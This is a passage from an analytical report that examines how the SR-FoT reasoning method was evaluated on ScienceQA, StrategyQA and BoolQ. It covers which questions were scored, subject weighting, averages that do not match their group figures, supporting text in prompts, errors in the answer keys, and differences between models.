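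### ScienceQA without its images

Wan and colleagues scored 2,224 of the 4,241 ScienceQA test questions, describing them as those that "only have a text context". Far fewer questions fit that description. Lu and colleagues count 10,220 questions with a text context in the whole benchmark, of which 6,532 also have an image. The remaining 3,688 are 17.4% of the benchmark, which would be about 740 questions in the test set. Another 7,188 have neither a text context nor an image. Together, the questions without an image make up 51.3% of the benchmark, or about 2,175 in a test set of this size, which is much closer to the number scored.

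Judging by the exact counts, Wan and colleagues almost certainly used every question without an image. *scienceQA_text_only*, a copy of the benchmark on the data-sharing site Hugging Face without the image questions, has 2,224 test questions. EvalScope's *science qa*, a page from the manual of a testing tool that scores the full test set, lists 2,017 images for 4,241 questions, which also leaves 2,224 without an image. About two-thirds of those 2,224 questions have no text context either.

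Not every question with an image needs it. *MMICL* (2023), a paper on models that read both text and images, sorts the 2,017 test questions with images into 1,012 that need the image and 1,005 that don't. One of the 1,005 asks whether the strawberry poison frog or the Surinam horned frog is camouflaged among dead leaves. The instructions that accompany the SR-FoT code mention items that "don't need images", and by *MMICL*'s count that set would have 3,229 questions.

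Conversely, *Scientific Reasoning* (2025), an assessment of models on ScienceQA, reports that some questions lack an image they need. A model can only guess at these, which lowers the highest accuracy any method can reach.

The missing text matters especially for SR-FoT, because its prompts repeatedly refer to a context. In the second call, for example, the model is told to give a major premise that is "found or supported in the context". For most of the ScienceQA questions, that context can only be the list of answer options. In the rhyme example, the options were just three words, so the model must have supplied the rule about rhyming from its own knowledge.

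The choice of questions also changes the accuracy expected from random guessing. Lu and colleagues picked options at random for the whole test set three times. The guesses were 47.45% accurate on questions with a text context (with or without an image), 40.08% on questions with an image, and 33.66% on questions with neither. The average was 39.83%. From these figures, chance accuracy is about 40% on the 2,224 questions without an image, and roughly 50% on those with a text context but no image.

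Gains can differ even more between groups of questions. In the original experiments, chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-3's accuracy on the full test set by 1.2 points. Lu and colleagues report accuracy for several groups, and the figures for all questions without an image were calculated from these by subtraction. Accuracies are in percent and gains in percentage points.

| Questions | Answer only | Answer, then lecture and explanation | Gain |
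|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,241 | 73.97 | 75.17 | 1.20 |
| With an image | 67.28 | 67.43 | 0.15 |
| Without an image (calculated) | 80.0 | 82.2 | 2.2 |
| With a text context | 74.44 | 74.68 | 0.24 |
| With neither | 77.42 | 79.93 | 2.51 |

GPT-3 can't read images, so Lu and colleagues gave it captions written by another model. It also answered before it explained, so the gain doesn't come from reasoning. The gain from the same replies is 0.15 or 2.5 points, depending on which replies are counted. The published gain would have been almost twice as large on the questions used for SR-FoT.

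The 88.4% human accuracy that Lu and colleagues report also covers the full test set. Human accuracy on the questions without an image works out to 89.2%, which is the fairer figure to compare with the SR-FoT table.

### The mix of subjects

An overall gain is the average of the gains on each kind of question, weighted by that kind's share of the questions. Wan and colleagues break down their ScienceQA results for DeepSeek-V2 by subject.

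| | Natural science | Social science | Language science | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (%) | 89.4 | 92.0 | 84.1 | 87.0 |
| CoT (%) | 91.6 | 96.0 | 84.8 | 88.6 |
| SR-FoT (%) | 95.0 | 97.6 | 85.7 | 91.8 |
| Gain, CoT over Base | 2.2 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Gain, SR-FoT over CoT | 3.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 3.2 |

Chain of thought gains 1.6 points over the direct answer when every question counts equally. If every subject counts equally, the gain is (2.2 + 4.0 + 0.7) / 3, or 2.3 points. Both averages are legitimate, but the second gives great weight to a subject with few questions.

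Wan and colleagues don't state how many questions each subject has, but their social-science accuracies are all multiples of 0.8 points, which fits 125 questions worth 0.8 points each. If so, the 4.0-point gain in social science is five more correct answers, too few for a reliable estimate. With social science at 5.6% of the questions, the Base and CoT averages imply that about 46.6% are natural science and 47.8% are language science. These weights reproduce the reported gain of 1.6 points (0.466 × 2.2 + 0.056 × 4.0 + 0.478 × 0.7 = 1.6).

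The full test set has a very different mix of subjects, about 53% natural, 21% social and 26% language science. These shares reproduce the averages of the models that Lu and colleagues tested. Many social-science questions come with an image, so leaving out questions with images removes most of the social science and nearly doubles the share of language science. If chain of thought gained as much in each subject on the full test set as it does on the questions without images, its overall gain would be 2.2 points instead of 1.6. The gains on questions with images would probably differ, though, so this only illustrates the effect of the subject mix.

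SR-FoT's advantage over chain of thought also depends on the kind of question. It is 0.9 points in language science, the subject of the rhyme example, and 3.4 points in natural science. It is 0.6 points in grades 1 to 6 and 4.4 points in grades 7 to 12, so a benchmark with only the younger grades would show almost no difference between the two methods.

### Averages that don't match their groups

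SR-FoT's reported average accuracy on ScienceQA is 91.8%, which is higher than its accuracy in both grades 1 to 6 (91.4%) and grades 7 to 12 (89.9%). This is impossible if the two groups include every question, as they should, since ScienceQA covers grades 1 to 12. The figures are the same in the January 2025 version of the paper and in the version that AAAI published.

The Base and CoT rows imply that about 58% of the questions are from grades 1 to 6, so we can estimate SR-FoT's average as 0.58 × 91.4 + 0.42 × 89.9, or 90.8%. Using the subject shares instead gives 90.7%. The table shows both estimates for every method and reduced version of SR-FoT in the breakdown. All figures are percentages.

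| Method or version | Reported average | Calculated from grades | Calculated from subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 87.0 | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| CoT | 88.6 | 88.6 | 88.6 |
| SC-CoT | 88.6 | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| C-CoT | 88.5 | 88.7 | 88.7 |
| SR-FoT without explanation | 90.4 | 89.3 | 89.2 |
| SR-FoT without major premise | 90.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 |
| SR-FoT without minor premise | 87.7 | 87.7 | 87.7 |
| SR-FoT in a single call | 89.8 | 88.9 | 88.9 |
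| SR-FoT without the minor-premise question | 89.4 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| SR-FoT | 91.8 | 90.8 | 90.7 |
| SC-SR-FoT | 93.0 | 92.9 | 92.9 |

The Base and CoT averages match by construction, because the shares come from those two rows. Five of the other nine averages also match to within 0.2 points. The remaining four, including SR-FoT, are about a point higher than either calculation. Rounding would shift the calculated figures by a few tenths of a point at most, so it can't explain the difference. Either these averages or their group figures must be wrong, and we can't tell which from the tables.

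If the group figures are right, SR-FoT gains about 2.2 points over chain of thought here instead of the reported 3.2, which is SR-FoT's largest gain over chain of thought in the main results table. SR-FoT would still have the highest accuracy of the single-round methods.

The same check works for the two ablation values that are swapped between tables, 87.7% and 89.8%. Without a minor premise, accuracy is 87.3% in both natural and language science and 94.4% in social science. Social science makes up 5.6% of the questions, so the average has to be 87.7%, whatever the balance between the other two subjects. The single-call version should average 88.9%, which matches neither table.

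The measured benefit of splitting the work into five calls depends on which figures are used. The full method is ahead of the single-call version by 2.0 or 4.1 points in the reported averages, depending on the table, and by about 1.8 points according to the group figures. It beats every reduced version in all these calculations, so the ablation still supports the claim that each part contributes.

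### Facts and paragraphs in StrategyQA prompts

Supporting text can change accuracy far more than a reasoning prompt does. Lu and colleagues showed this on ScienceQA by giving GPT-3 the benchmark's own lecture or explanation along with the question. The lecture, which covers only the general topic, left accuracy about the same, at 73.59%, while the explanation raised it to 94.03%. Explanations often state the answer outright. The example question on the Hugging Face page for *ScienceQA* is which of four American states is farthest north, and its explanation ends with "West Virginia is farthest north."

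The Allen Institute for AI publishes StrategyQA's 490 test questions without answers, so researchers who test prompts usually use the 2,290 training questions. These come with answers, reasoning steps, Wikipedia paragraphs, a short description of the Wikipedia term that prompted the question, and facts from the question's writer.

One training question is whether sunlight can travel to the deepest part of the Black Sea. Its two facts are that the Black Sea has a maximum depth of 2,212 metres and that sunlight does not penetrate water below 1,000 metres. A model given only the question has to work out which facts matter and recall them, but with the facts in the prompt it only has to compare two numbers.

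Studies differ in the supporting text they supply and the questions they score. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026), a study of how much models rely on their written reasoning, puts the facts, the steps and the evidence into the prompt. *Knowledge Corpus Error in Question Answering* (Lee, Oh and Thorne, 2023) supplies the Wikipedia paragraphs, either verbatim or paraphrased by a language model. *Rethinking with Retrieval* (2023), which checks a model's reasoning against Wikipedia, scores a random tenth of the training set. With 229 questions instead of all 2,290, each answer is worth 0.44 percentage points and chance error is about three times as large.

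| Paper | Questions scored | Text used besides the question |
|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues | 490 (test set) | None, retrieved paragraphs, or the annotators' paragraphs |
| Kojima and colleagues | 2,290 | None |
| *Rethinking with Retrieval* | 229 | Retrieved paragraphs, to check the model's reasoning |
| Lee and colleagues | 2,290 | The annotators' paragraphs, original or paraphrased |
| *Bypassing the Rationale* | 2,290 | Facts, reasoning steps and evidence |
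| Wan and colleagues | 2,290 | A "context" that the main text does not identify |

Supporting text does not always improve accuracy. Geva and colleagues trained a model that reached 63.6% without supporting text, compared with 53.9% for always giving the more common answer. Adding the annotators' paragraphs raised its accuracy to 70.7%, but adding paragraphs that a search system found using the question left it at 63.6%. *Better Retrieval May Not Lead to Better Question Answering* (2022) reports a possible reason, which is that a model trained on StrategyQA did not learn to focus on the relevant paragraphs, even when its input included all of them.

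Accuracy also depends on how the supporting text is written. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo answered 54.6% of the questions correctly with the annotators' paragraphs, 56.4% with its own paraphrases of them, and 70.5% with paraphrases by Claude, Anthropic's model. Claude scored 68.9% with the original paragraphs and 76.5% with its own paraphrases.

The paraphrasing model was given the question, so it could drop irrelevant material and do some of the reasoning in advance. For example, one question is whether Bruce Lee was absent from the University of Washington's graduation ceremony in 1964. According to the original paragraphs, he dropped out early that year. Claude's paraphrase adds that he therefore probably did not attend, which answers the question. A reasoning prompt can help less when the supporting text already contains the inference.

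The models in the SR-FoT comparison clearly had some context on StrategyQA, because Wan and colleagues tested removing it from the third call. The accuracies suggest that this context helped a lot. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 84.8% with a direct answer and 91.3% with chain of thought, well above the 70.5% the same model family reached with Claude's paraphrases. For comparison, Geva and colleagues measured a human accuracy of 87% on a sample of 100 questions.

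The facts from the question writers would explain such high accuracies, but the comparison is not conclusive. Wan and colleagues also put two worked examples in each prompt, and the two teams may have used different versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and different scoring rules. Questions that leaked into the training data could also raise accuracy, but they should have helped the model in both experiments.

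If the context did consist of the facts, StrategyQA no longer required the model to find them itself. In the Black Sea example, the facts already provide a major premise (sunlight does not penetrate below 1,000 metres) and a minor premise (the Black Sea is 2,212 metres deep). SR-FoT would be selecting and arranging premises it had been given, so its gains would show little about whether it helps a model find them. The comparison with chain of thought would still be fair as long as both prompts included the same facts, which seems likely because DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen scored above 90% even when answering directly.

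High accuracy also leaves little room for gains. DeepSeek-V2 answered 92.3% of the StrategyQA questions correctly without a reasoning prompt, so no method could have added more than 7.7 points. The same method could show a much larger gain in a paper where the models receive only the question, or a smaller one if those models lack the necessary facts.

### BoolQ with and without the passage

Researchers can also leave out the BoolQ passages to test the model's recall. *Why Does ChatGPT Fall Short in Providing Truthful Answers?* (Zheng, Huang and Chang, 2023) compared several kinds of supporting text on a sample of 1,000 BoolQ questions, using the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

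| Text supplied with the question | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 71.0 |
| Full Wikipedia names of the people or things in the question | 75.5 |
| The Wikipedia section that contains the evidence | 77.0 |
| Opening sentences of the relevant articles, without the evidence | 78.9 |
| Only the sentence with the evidence | 86.9 |

The evidence sentence raised accuracy by 15.9 points, while the whole section around it raised accuracy by only 6. Background sentences that did not contain the evidence did 1.9 points better than the whole section. Zheng and colleagues suggest that such background helps the model recall what it already knows, but with a sample of 1,000, a difference this small could be due to chance.

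Wan and colleagues describe BoolQ as a reading-comprehension benchmark and their prompts include a context, so the models almost certainly received the passages. GPT-3.5-turbo's direct-answer accuracy of 79.4% fits this, since it lies between Zheng and colleagues' results with a whole section and with a single sentence. BoolQ passages average 108 tokens, so they are usually longer than one sentence and probably shorter than most sections.

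SR-FoT's fifth and final call no longer includes the passage. If the premises leave out something important, the model can't go back for it, whereas a model with a chain-of-thought prompt can refer to the passage until it answers. Of the 50 wrong BoolQ answers that Wan and colleagues examined, 34 went wrong before the final call: 10 in the major premise, 14 in the minor-premise question and 10 in the minor premise. Even so, SR-FoT scored 1.3 to 2.3 points above chain of thought on BoolQ with all three models, so any loss from withholding the passage was smaller than the gains elsewhere.

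## What a correct choice shows: guessing, wrong labels and shortcuts

A model can match the answer key without sound reasoning because it guessed correctly, because the key contains the same mistake, or because the options revealed the answer. It can also reason well and be marked wrong because the key is wrong. SR-FoT's gain of 1.3 to 2.3 points over chain of thought on BoolQ means that more of its answers matched the key, but other evidence is needed to show that better reasoning produced the gain.

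### Guessing

On yes/no questions, always giving the more common answer does at least as well as tossing a coin. Clark and colleagues report that 62.17% of the answers in the BoolQ development set are yes, so a program that always answers yes gets that score without reading anything. StrategyQA is closer to balanced because Geva and colleagues adjusted the mix of required answers while building the dataset. Yes is the answer to 46.8% of the training questions, so always answering no scores 53.2%.

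Lucky guesses usually make a gain look smaller. With GPT-3.5-turbo on BoolQ, chain of thought scored 79.4% and SR-FoT 81.7%. Suppose the model either works out the answer or guesses yes or no at random. To score 79.4%, it must work out 58.8% of the questions and guess half of the remaining 41.2% correctly. To score 81.7%, it must work out 63.4%. The 2.3-point gain would then mean that the model worked out another 4.6% of the questions, half of which it would otherwise have guessed correctly. This conversion is rough because real models have partial knowledge.

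### A tendency to say yes

A prompt can also raise accuracy on yes/no questions by making a model answer yes more often. If the model estimates how strongly a passage supports yes, and answers yes when the estimate is above some threshold, a new prompt might lower the threshold without making the estimates more accurate.

The table shows what would happen to a model that gets 80% of both kinds of question right at a middle threshold. It assumes the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, one for each correct answer. All figures are percentages.

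| Threshold for saying yes | Correct when the answer is yes | Correct when the answer is no | Accuracy on BoolQ | Accuracy on StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70.0 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| Middle | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Low | 87.0 | 71.1 | 81.0 | 78.6 |

Going from the high threshold to the low one raises accuracy on BoolQ by 4.3 points, although the model is no better at telling "yes" questions from "no" questions. It gets about 346 more of the 2,033 "yes" questions right and about 205 more of the 1,237 "no" questions wrong. On StrategyQA, where "no" is slightly more common, the same change lowers accuracy by 0.8 points.

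Reporting accuracy separately for yes and no questions exposes such a shift, because one figure rises while the other falls. If both rise, the method has improved the model's ability to tell yes questions from no questions. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two figures, is also a useful check. In this example it rises from 78.8% to 79.1%, so almost all of the gain disappears.

The main tables in the SR-FoT paper don't report results separately for questions whose correct answer is yes and those whose correct answer is no. SR-FoT improved results on both BoolQ and StrategyQA with all three models, though, and a general shift towards answering yes would help on BoolQ but not usually on StrategyQA. The prompts for the two benchmarks contain different worked examples, so they could still have shifted the models' answers in different directions.

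### Errors in the answer key

Only one annotator labelled each BoolQ question. To check the labels, three of the paper's authors answered 110 randomly chosen questions and settled disagreements by discussion. The original labels matched their answers 90% of the time. Of the 11 mismatches, six were ambiguous or debatable and five were clear errors in which the annotator had misunderstood the passage. Clark and colleagues considered this good enough to keep using single annotators, which let them collect more questions. With a sample of 110, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%.

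A later audit found more disagreement. Rosenthal, Bornea and colleagues (2021), in *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?*, had annotators relabel 2,378 BoolQ development questions without seeing the original answers. All five annotators labelled 247 of these. A majority of the five agreed with the original label on 85.0% of the 247, reversed it on 6.5%, and called the question unanswerable on 19.4% (the categories overlap).

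One question they found unanswerable is whether American Nintendo 64 games work in Australia, which the passage never mentions. Another question, whether you need to say "check" in chess, has two defensible answers because, according to its passage, players usually announce check in informal games but rarely in formal competitions.

The audit probably overstates the problem for BoolQ as researchers normally use it. Its annotators read 500 words from a different version of Wikipedia, so they may sometimes have lacked the original evidence or seen extra evidence for the opposite answer. The two teams also treated unmentioned facts differently. Clark and colleagues accept "no" when the passage would have mentioned the fact if it were true, and they put 6.6% of questions in this category. Rosenthal and colleagues thought a missing fact might mean "no" but did not consider that clear.

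This matters for comparing prompts because a careful model may reply that the passage does not settle the question, and that reply is marked wrong. If 4% of replies were like this, a prompt that made the model choose yes or no would gain about 2 points from random guessing alone. SR-FoT's fourth call tells the model to answer "only based on the context", which might encourage such replies, but its final call asks for an answer to the original question.

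Wrong labels can also make a gain look smaller than it is. Let *L* be the share of correct labels and *t* the share of questions a model truly gets right. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the annotator's, measured accuracy on yes/no questions is *tL* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *L*), where the second term counts wrong answers marked correct because the label is also wrong. When *L* is 0.9, a perfect model scores 90%, and a true gain of 5 points appears as 4.

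The best BoolQ score in the SR-FoT comparison is 89.4%, for SC-SR-FoT with DeepSeek-V2. If *L* is 0.9, the model would have to be right on more than 99% of the questions, which is hard to believe. If only the five clear errors count as wrong labels, *L* is about 0.95 and the model's true accuracy is 93%. Alternatively, the model may tend to misread the same passages as the annotators did, in which case its accuracy could exceed 90%.

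Near this level, a gain of a few points may come from questions with disputed answers. On BoolQ with DeepSeek-V2, SC-SR-FoT is 2.0 points ahead of SC-CoT, or about 65 questions. At the 10% rate of disagreement, about 327 of the 3,270 labels are open to dispute, so all of the gain could come from them, though there is no evidence that it does. Rescoring the saved replies on only the questions with undisputed labels would show whether the gain remains.

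Other benchmarks have the same problem. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes an audit of 15 benchmark subsets, in which researchers looked for questions where several leading models disagreed with the key or with each other. In four subsets, including GSM8K, the share of mislabelled or badly written questions was larger than the models' reported error rate. This method misses wrong labels that all the models agree with, so the true share could be higher.

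### Human accuracy

StrategyQA seems to have a more reliable answer key. Experts with web access checked the answers to 100 questions. They agreed with 94, disagreed with two, and found the other four ambiguous or impossible to settle. A perfect model that matched the key on half of those four would score about 96%. SC-SR-FoT with DeepSeek-V2 scored 95.0%, which leaves little room to show further improvement.

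This is well above the 87% human accuracy that Geva and colleagues report, but that figure measures something else. The people tested had co-written the paper, and they could search Wikipedia and look up the list of reasoning steps, though they used the list for only 14% of the questions. They failed on 10% of the questions mainly because they couldn't find the evidence, and on 3% because the question was ambiguous. Geva and colleagues warn that human accuracy is not necessarily an upper limit, since machines may be better at finding the right paragraphs.

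A model may therefore score above 87% because it had the relevant facts, without reasoning better than a person. If the SR-FoT prompts included the question writers' facts, those facts would also have helped the model match any wrong answers in the key, because the writers had supplied them to justify those answers.

The 88.4% human accuracy on ScienceQA comes from crowd workers who had at least a high school degree and had passed a qualification test. They scored 91.6% on questions for grades 1 to 6 and 82.4% on those for grades 7 to 12, which suggests that many of their mistakes came from forgetting school science. Their 11.6% error rate therefore doesn't mean that 11.6% of the labels are wrong. According to the benchmark's Hugging Face page, experts corrected wrong annotations by hand.

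### Answering without the question

Someone who hasn't seen a multiple-choice question can sometimes work out the answer from the options. In the ScienceQA example, the options *bib*, *job* and *sob* suggest a question about which word does not rhyme, and *bib* is the one that doesn't.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models on 1,000 questions each from MMLU, Super GPQA (graduate-level questions) and ARC (school science questions, the closest of the three to ScienceQA). Each model answered with the full question and with only the options, both directly and after reasoning. The prompt encouraged the models to use "any strategy necessary".

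All the models scored well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning produced a statistically significant gain in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark with the full question, and in 15 with the options alone. The table gives the options-only accuracies on ARC for six of the models, in percent, with gains in percentage points.

| Model | Direct answer | After reasoning | Gain |
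|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3 | 48.4 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1 | 53.5 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4 | 52.9 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3 | 44.4 | 1.1 |
| Command R | 45.3 | 44.4 | −0.9 |

GPT-5 Mini thus gained 6.5 points from reasoning without being given the question, which is more than SR-FoT's largest gain over chain of thought in its table. Accuracy also depended partly on whether models guessed. With a more standard prompt, Flash-Lite's accuracy after reasoning fell from 48.4% to 41.3%, and the researchers' preliminary analysis suggests that such drops came mainly from models declining to answer.

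Balepur and colleagues argue that answering correctly without seeing the question is not necessarily a defect. One of them classified the strategies in 180 samples of reasoning on ARC, all produced by models that saw only the answer options. Half had led to the right answer, and a second researcher checked 20 of the 180 classifications. Some of the reasoning used shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. Given oil, coal, trees and aluminium, for example, one model guessed that the question asked for a renewable resource and chose trees.

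When a model tried to infer the question, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time if it answered correctly and 9% of the time if it answered wrongly. Shallow cues were more common in reasoning that failed. The researchers couldn't rule out that the models had seen the questions in training, but none of the inferred questions repeated the original word for word.

Written reasoning may not show how a model chose its answer, so Balepur and colleagues treat it as soft evidence. Their checks included testing whether GPT-5 could predict the chosen answer from the reasoning, which it did more than 90% of the time. They also show how to repair a flawed question, using one that asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction. A Gemini model picked the car engine without seeing the question because the other options belonged in a kitchen. After the researchers replaced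 the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer found the answer from the options alone.

Inferring a question from its options takes knowledge and skill, so their argument is a convincing defence of the models. But a correct choice still isn't good evidence that a model followed the reasoning the question was meant to test. Every method in the SR-FoT comparison on ScienceQA had the options, so all of them could have inferred questions this way. Running chain of thought and SR-FoT without the questions would show whether one of them does it better.

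Lu and colleagues ran a related test with a small model that they trained on ScienceQA. Given only the question, the model did no better overall than random guessing. Given the question and options, but no other text or image, it scored 54.44%. They concluded that the benchmark was robust, but the question-only results differed widely between subjects. The model scored 47.0% in language science, where random guessing gets 29.3%, and 27.2% in social science, where guessing gets 46.1%. Nearly half of the questions in the SR-FoT comparison appear to be language science. However, a prompted model has less opportunity to learn such patterns because it has not trained on the benchmark.

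The options in a yes/no question give no clue to the answer, but other parts of the prompt might. A model that Clark and colleagues trained on BoolQ scored 64.5% from the question alone and 66.7% from the passage alone, only slightly above the 62.2% for always answering yes. For StrategyQA, Geva and colleagues kept retraining three of their filtering models on the questions collected so far, and rejected new questions that all three answered correctly. This removed many questions with recognisable patterns.

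### Checking the reasoning

The most direct way to check whether reasoning has improved is to read it. Correct answers often come with faulty explanations. On ScienceQA, GPT-3 answered 75.2% of questions correctly, but human judges found only 65.2% of its explanations relevant, correct and complete. Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2024) found that up to 31% of GPT-4's correct answers to multi-step questions relied on incorrect knowledge.

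The table gives the counts from Wan and colleagues' hand check of GPT-3.5-turbo replies. They called a reply rigorous if every step was sound. The last column gives the probability that a difference at least this large, in either direction, would arise by chance if the two methods were equally rigorous. The calculation treats the two sets of 50 replies as separate samples.

| Benchmark | Rigorous with SR-FoT | Rigorous with CoT | Probability by chance |
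|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 41 of 50 | 38 of 50 | 62% |
| StrategyQA | 46 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 74% |
| BoolQ | 48 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 3% |

Only the BoolQ difference is hard to attribute to chance. If both methods answered the same 50 questions, a difference this large would occur by chance between 1% and 4% of the time, depending on how many questions both got wrong, while the other two differences could easily be due to chance. With three comparisons, one result at the 3% level is suggestive but not strong evidence. Pooling the benchmarks gives 135 rigorous replies against 122, each out of 150, a difference that would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

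The paper's main text doesn't state who the judges were, how many there were, or whether they knew which method had produced each reply. Hiding the method would have taken some work, because SR-FoT replies come in named stages such as "Major Premise Production". Judges who expect syllogisms to be more rigorous might rate them favorably when unsure.

The BoolQ count is also hard to reconcile with the accuracy table. SR-FoT with GPT-3.5-turbo answered 81.7% of BoolQ questions correctly, so a random 50 should include about 41 correct answers, yet 48 replies were judged rigorous. In a separate analysis of 50 wrong BoolQ answers, Wan and colleagues traced every error to a faulty reasoning stage. By that standard, all 48 rigorous replies must have had correct answers, but a random sample of 50 would include 48 or more correct answers only about three times in a thousand. The chain-of-thought count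 of 40 fits its accuracy of 79.4%.

Wrong labels could explain part of the mismatch, since sound reasoning leads to a "wrong" answer when the answer key is wrong. At the rate of clear errors that Clark and colleagues found, about ten of the 50 wrong answers would be of this kind. The error analysis had no category for them, so the judges must have put any such answers under one of the four types of reasoning error. The judges may also have been more lenient when they checked for rigour than when they looked for the cause of a known mistake, or the 50 cases may have included unusually many correct answers.

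## Differences between the underlying models

In the SR-FoT comparison, a chain-of-thought prompt raised accuracy on 2,290 StrategyQA questions by 6.5 points with GPT-3.5-turbo (about 149 more correct answers) and by 0.2 points with Qwen1.5-32B-Chat (about 5 more), and lowered it by 0.5 points with DeepSeek-V2 (about 11 fewer).

Most of this variation comes from the direct answers, whose accuracy ranges from 84.8% to 92.3%. With chain of thought, all three models score between 91.0% and 91.8%. The main question is therefore why GPT-3.5-turbo did so much worse without written reasoning.

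The pattern of older models gaining more from chain of thought holds only on StrategyQA. On ScienceQA, DeepSeek-V2 gained the most (1.6 points), while GPT-3.5-turbo gained 1.0 and Qwen lost 0.3. On BoolQ, no model gained.

### Room for improvement

Wan and colleagues say DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen gained little because their direct answers were already good. On StrategyQA, DeepSeek-V2 had about half as much room to improve as GPT-3.5-turbo, 7.7 points against 15.2. One way to allow for this is to divide the gain by the initial error rate, which gives the error reduction. GPT-3.5-turbo's gain of 6.5 points removed 43% of its errors (6.5 / 15.2).

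If chain of thought had removed 43% of the errors in the other two models, DeepSeek-V2 would have gained 3.3 points and Qwen 3.9. Some of the remaining errors can't be corrected because the labels are wrong or debatable, but even if no model could score above 96%, the same calculation gives gains of 2.1 and 3.0 points. The measured changes were −0.5 and 0.2 points. Limited room for improvement could reduce a gain to zero, but it can't explain DeepSeek-V2's loss.

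Other figures in the table also count against this explanation. SR-FoT raised DeepSeek-V2 to 93.2% on StrategyQA, and to 95.0% with voting, so the model's direct answers left room for improvement. GPT-3.5-turbo had the most room to improve on BoolQ, where 20.6% of its direct answers were wrong, yet chain of thought did not improve its accuracy.

Room for improvement matters more when comparing the sizes of gains. SR-FoT scored 2.3 points above chain of thought on BoolQ with GPT-3.5-turbo, and 1.4 points above it on StrategyQA with DeepSeek-V2. The BoolQ gain is larger in points, but the error rate fell by 11% on BoolQ (from 20.6% to 18.3%) and by 17% on StrategyQA (from 8.2% to 6.8%).

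A third scale uses odds, the number of correct answers for each wrong one. The odds rose from 3.9 to 4.5 on BoolQ and from 11.2 to 13.7 on StrategyQA. The gain in log-odds is the natural logarithm of the new odds minus that of the old odds, which is 0.15 for BoolQ and 0.20 for StrategyQA. The table gives SR-FoT's gain over chain of thought on all three scales.

| Underlying model | Benchmark | Gain in points | Errors removed (%) | Gain in log-odds |
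|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | ScienceQA | 0.5 | 4 | 0.04 |
| | StrategyQA | 0.8 | 9 | 0.11 |
| | BoolQ | 2.3 | 11 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | ScienceQA | 3.2 | 28 | 0.36 |
| | StrategyQA | 1.4 | 17 | 0.20 |
| | BoolQ | 1.3 | 9 | 0.11 |
| Qwen1.5-32B-Chat | ScienceQA | 1.6 | 12 | 0.15 |
| | StrategyQA | 0.9 | 10 | 0.12 |
| | BoolQ | 1.6 | 9 | 0.12 |

The same gain is the largest on every scale, but it may be about a point too high. If accuracy is calculated from the subject and grade figures, SR-FoT would have removed about 19% of the errors in that comparison instead of 28%.

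Percentage points are the right measure for someone who wants to know how many more answers will be correct, since a gain of 2.3 points means 23 more per thousand questions, whatever the starting accuracy. Relative error reduction is more useful to someone who has to find and repair the mistakes, because it shows how much of that work goes away. However, it becomes erratic when accuracy is close to 100%. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, even if the difference is a handful of questions with doubtful labels.

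Log-odds suit comparisons between models with very different starting accuracies, because they treat both ends of the scale alike. A rise from 10% to 20% counts as much as one from 80% to 90%, although the first reduces errors by 11% and the second by 50%. But log-odds don't account for guessing or errors in the answer key.

Measuring gains in points or as a proportional reduction in errors can lead to opposite conclusions about which model benefits more. Ariel and colleagues list an example from a 2024 paper by Chung and colleagues on instruction training, which means training a model on many tasks phrased as instructions. A model with 8 billion parameters gained more points from this training than one with 540 billion, but the larger model's errors fell by a greater proportion.

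### Training that already teaches reasoning

A newer model may also gain less because its developers have already trained it to reason. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) argues that current instruction-trained models have been trained on so many step-by-step solutions that they write them without a special prompt. A prescribed style of reasoning may conflict with the one a model has learned, which could explain small losses like DeepSeek-V2's.

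If a model writes out its reasoning without being asked, its direct answers already get part of the benefit of a reasoning prompt, although this seems to be rare on yes/no questions. Training could also enable a model to combine a few facts without writing anything down. This fits the StrategyQA results fairly well, since the prompts there probably supplied the relevant facts, and DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen may have combined them in one step while GPT-3.5-turbo could do so only by writing out its reasoning. This explanation doesn't account for DeepSeek-V2 gaining more than GPT-3.5-turbo on ScienceQA.

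A better test is to compare successive versions of the same model. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) does this with three pairs: GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 (both with 7 billion parameters), and Mistral-7B and Mistral-Large. The models wrote 218 Python functions under five prompts, and the study tested whether the code worked. One prompt only described the task, one added two examples, and one asked for a step-by-step explanation. The other two extended the step-by-step prompt, one by asking for the reasoning in code and the other by adding both correct and deliberately wrong explanations ("contrastive" chain of thought).

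GPT-4o gained less than GPT-3.5-turbo from the more elaborate prompts, and sometimes did worse with them. Qwen2.5 still benefited substantially from examples and contrastive chain of thought. Mistral's gains from contrastive chain of thought persisted, but its gains from plain chain of thought shrank.

Rudyk and colleagues suggest that the newer GPT model has internalised the kind of reasoning these prompts ask for. This is plausible, but newer versions often differ in more than their training. Mistral-Large has 123 billion parameters, about 17 times as many as its predecessor, so size could account for the change. The Qwen models are the only pair known to be the same size, and the prompts remained useful for them. Writing code is also a rather different task from choosing yes or no.

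### Benchmark questions in the training data

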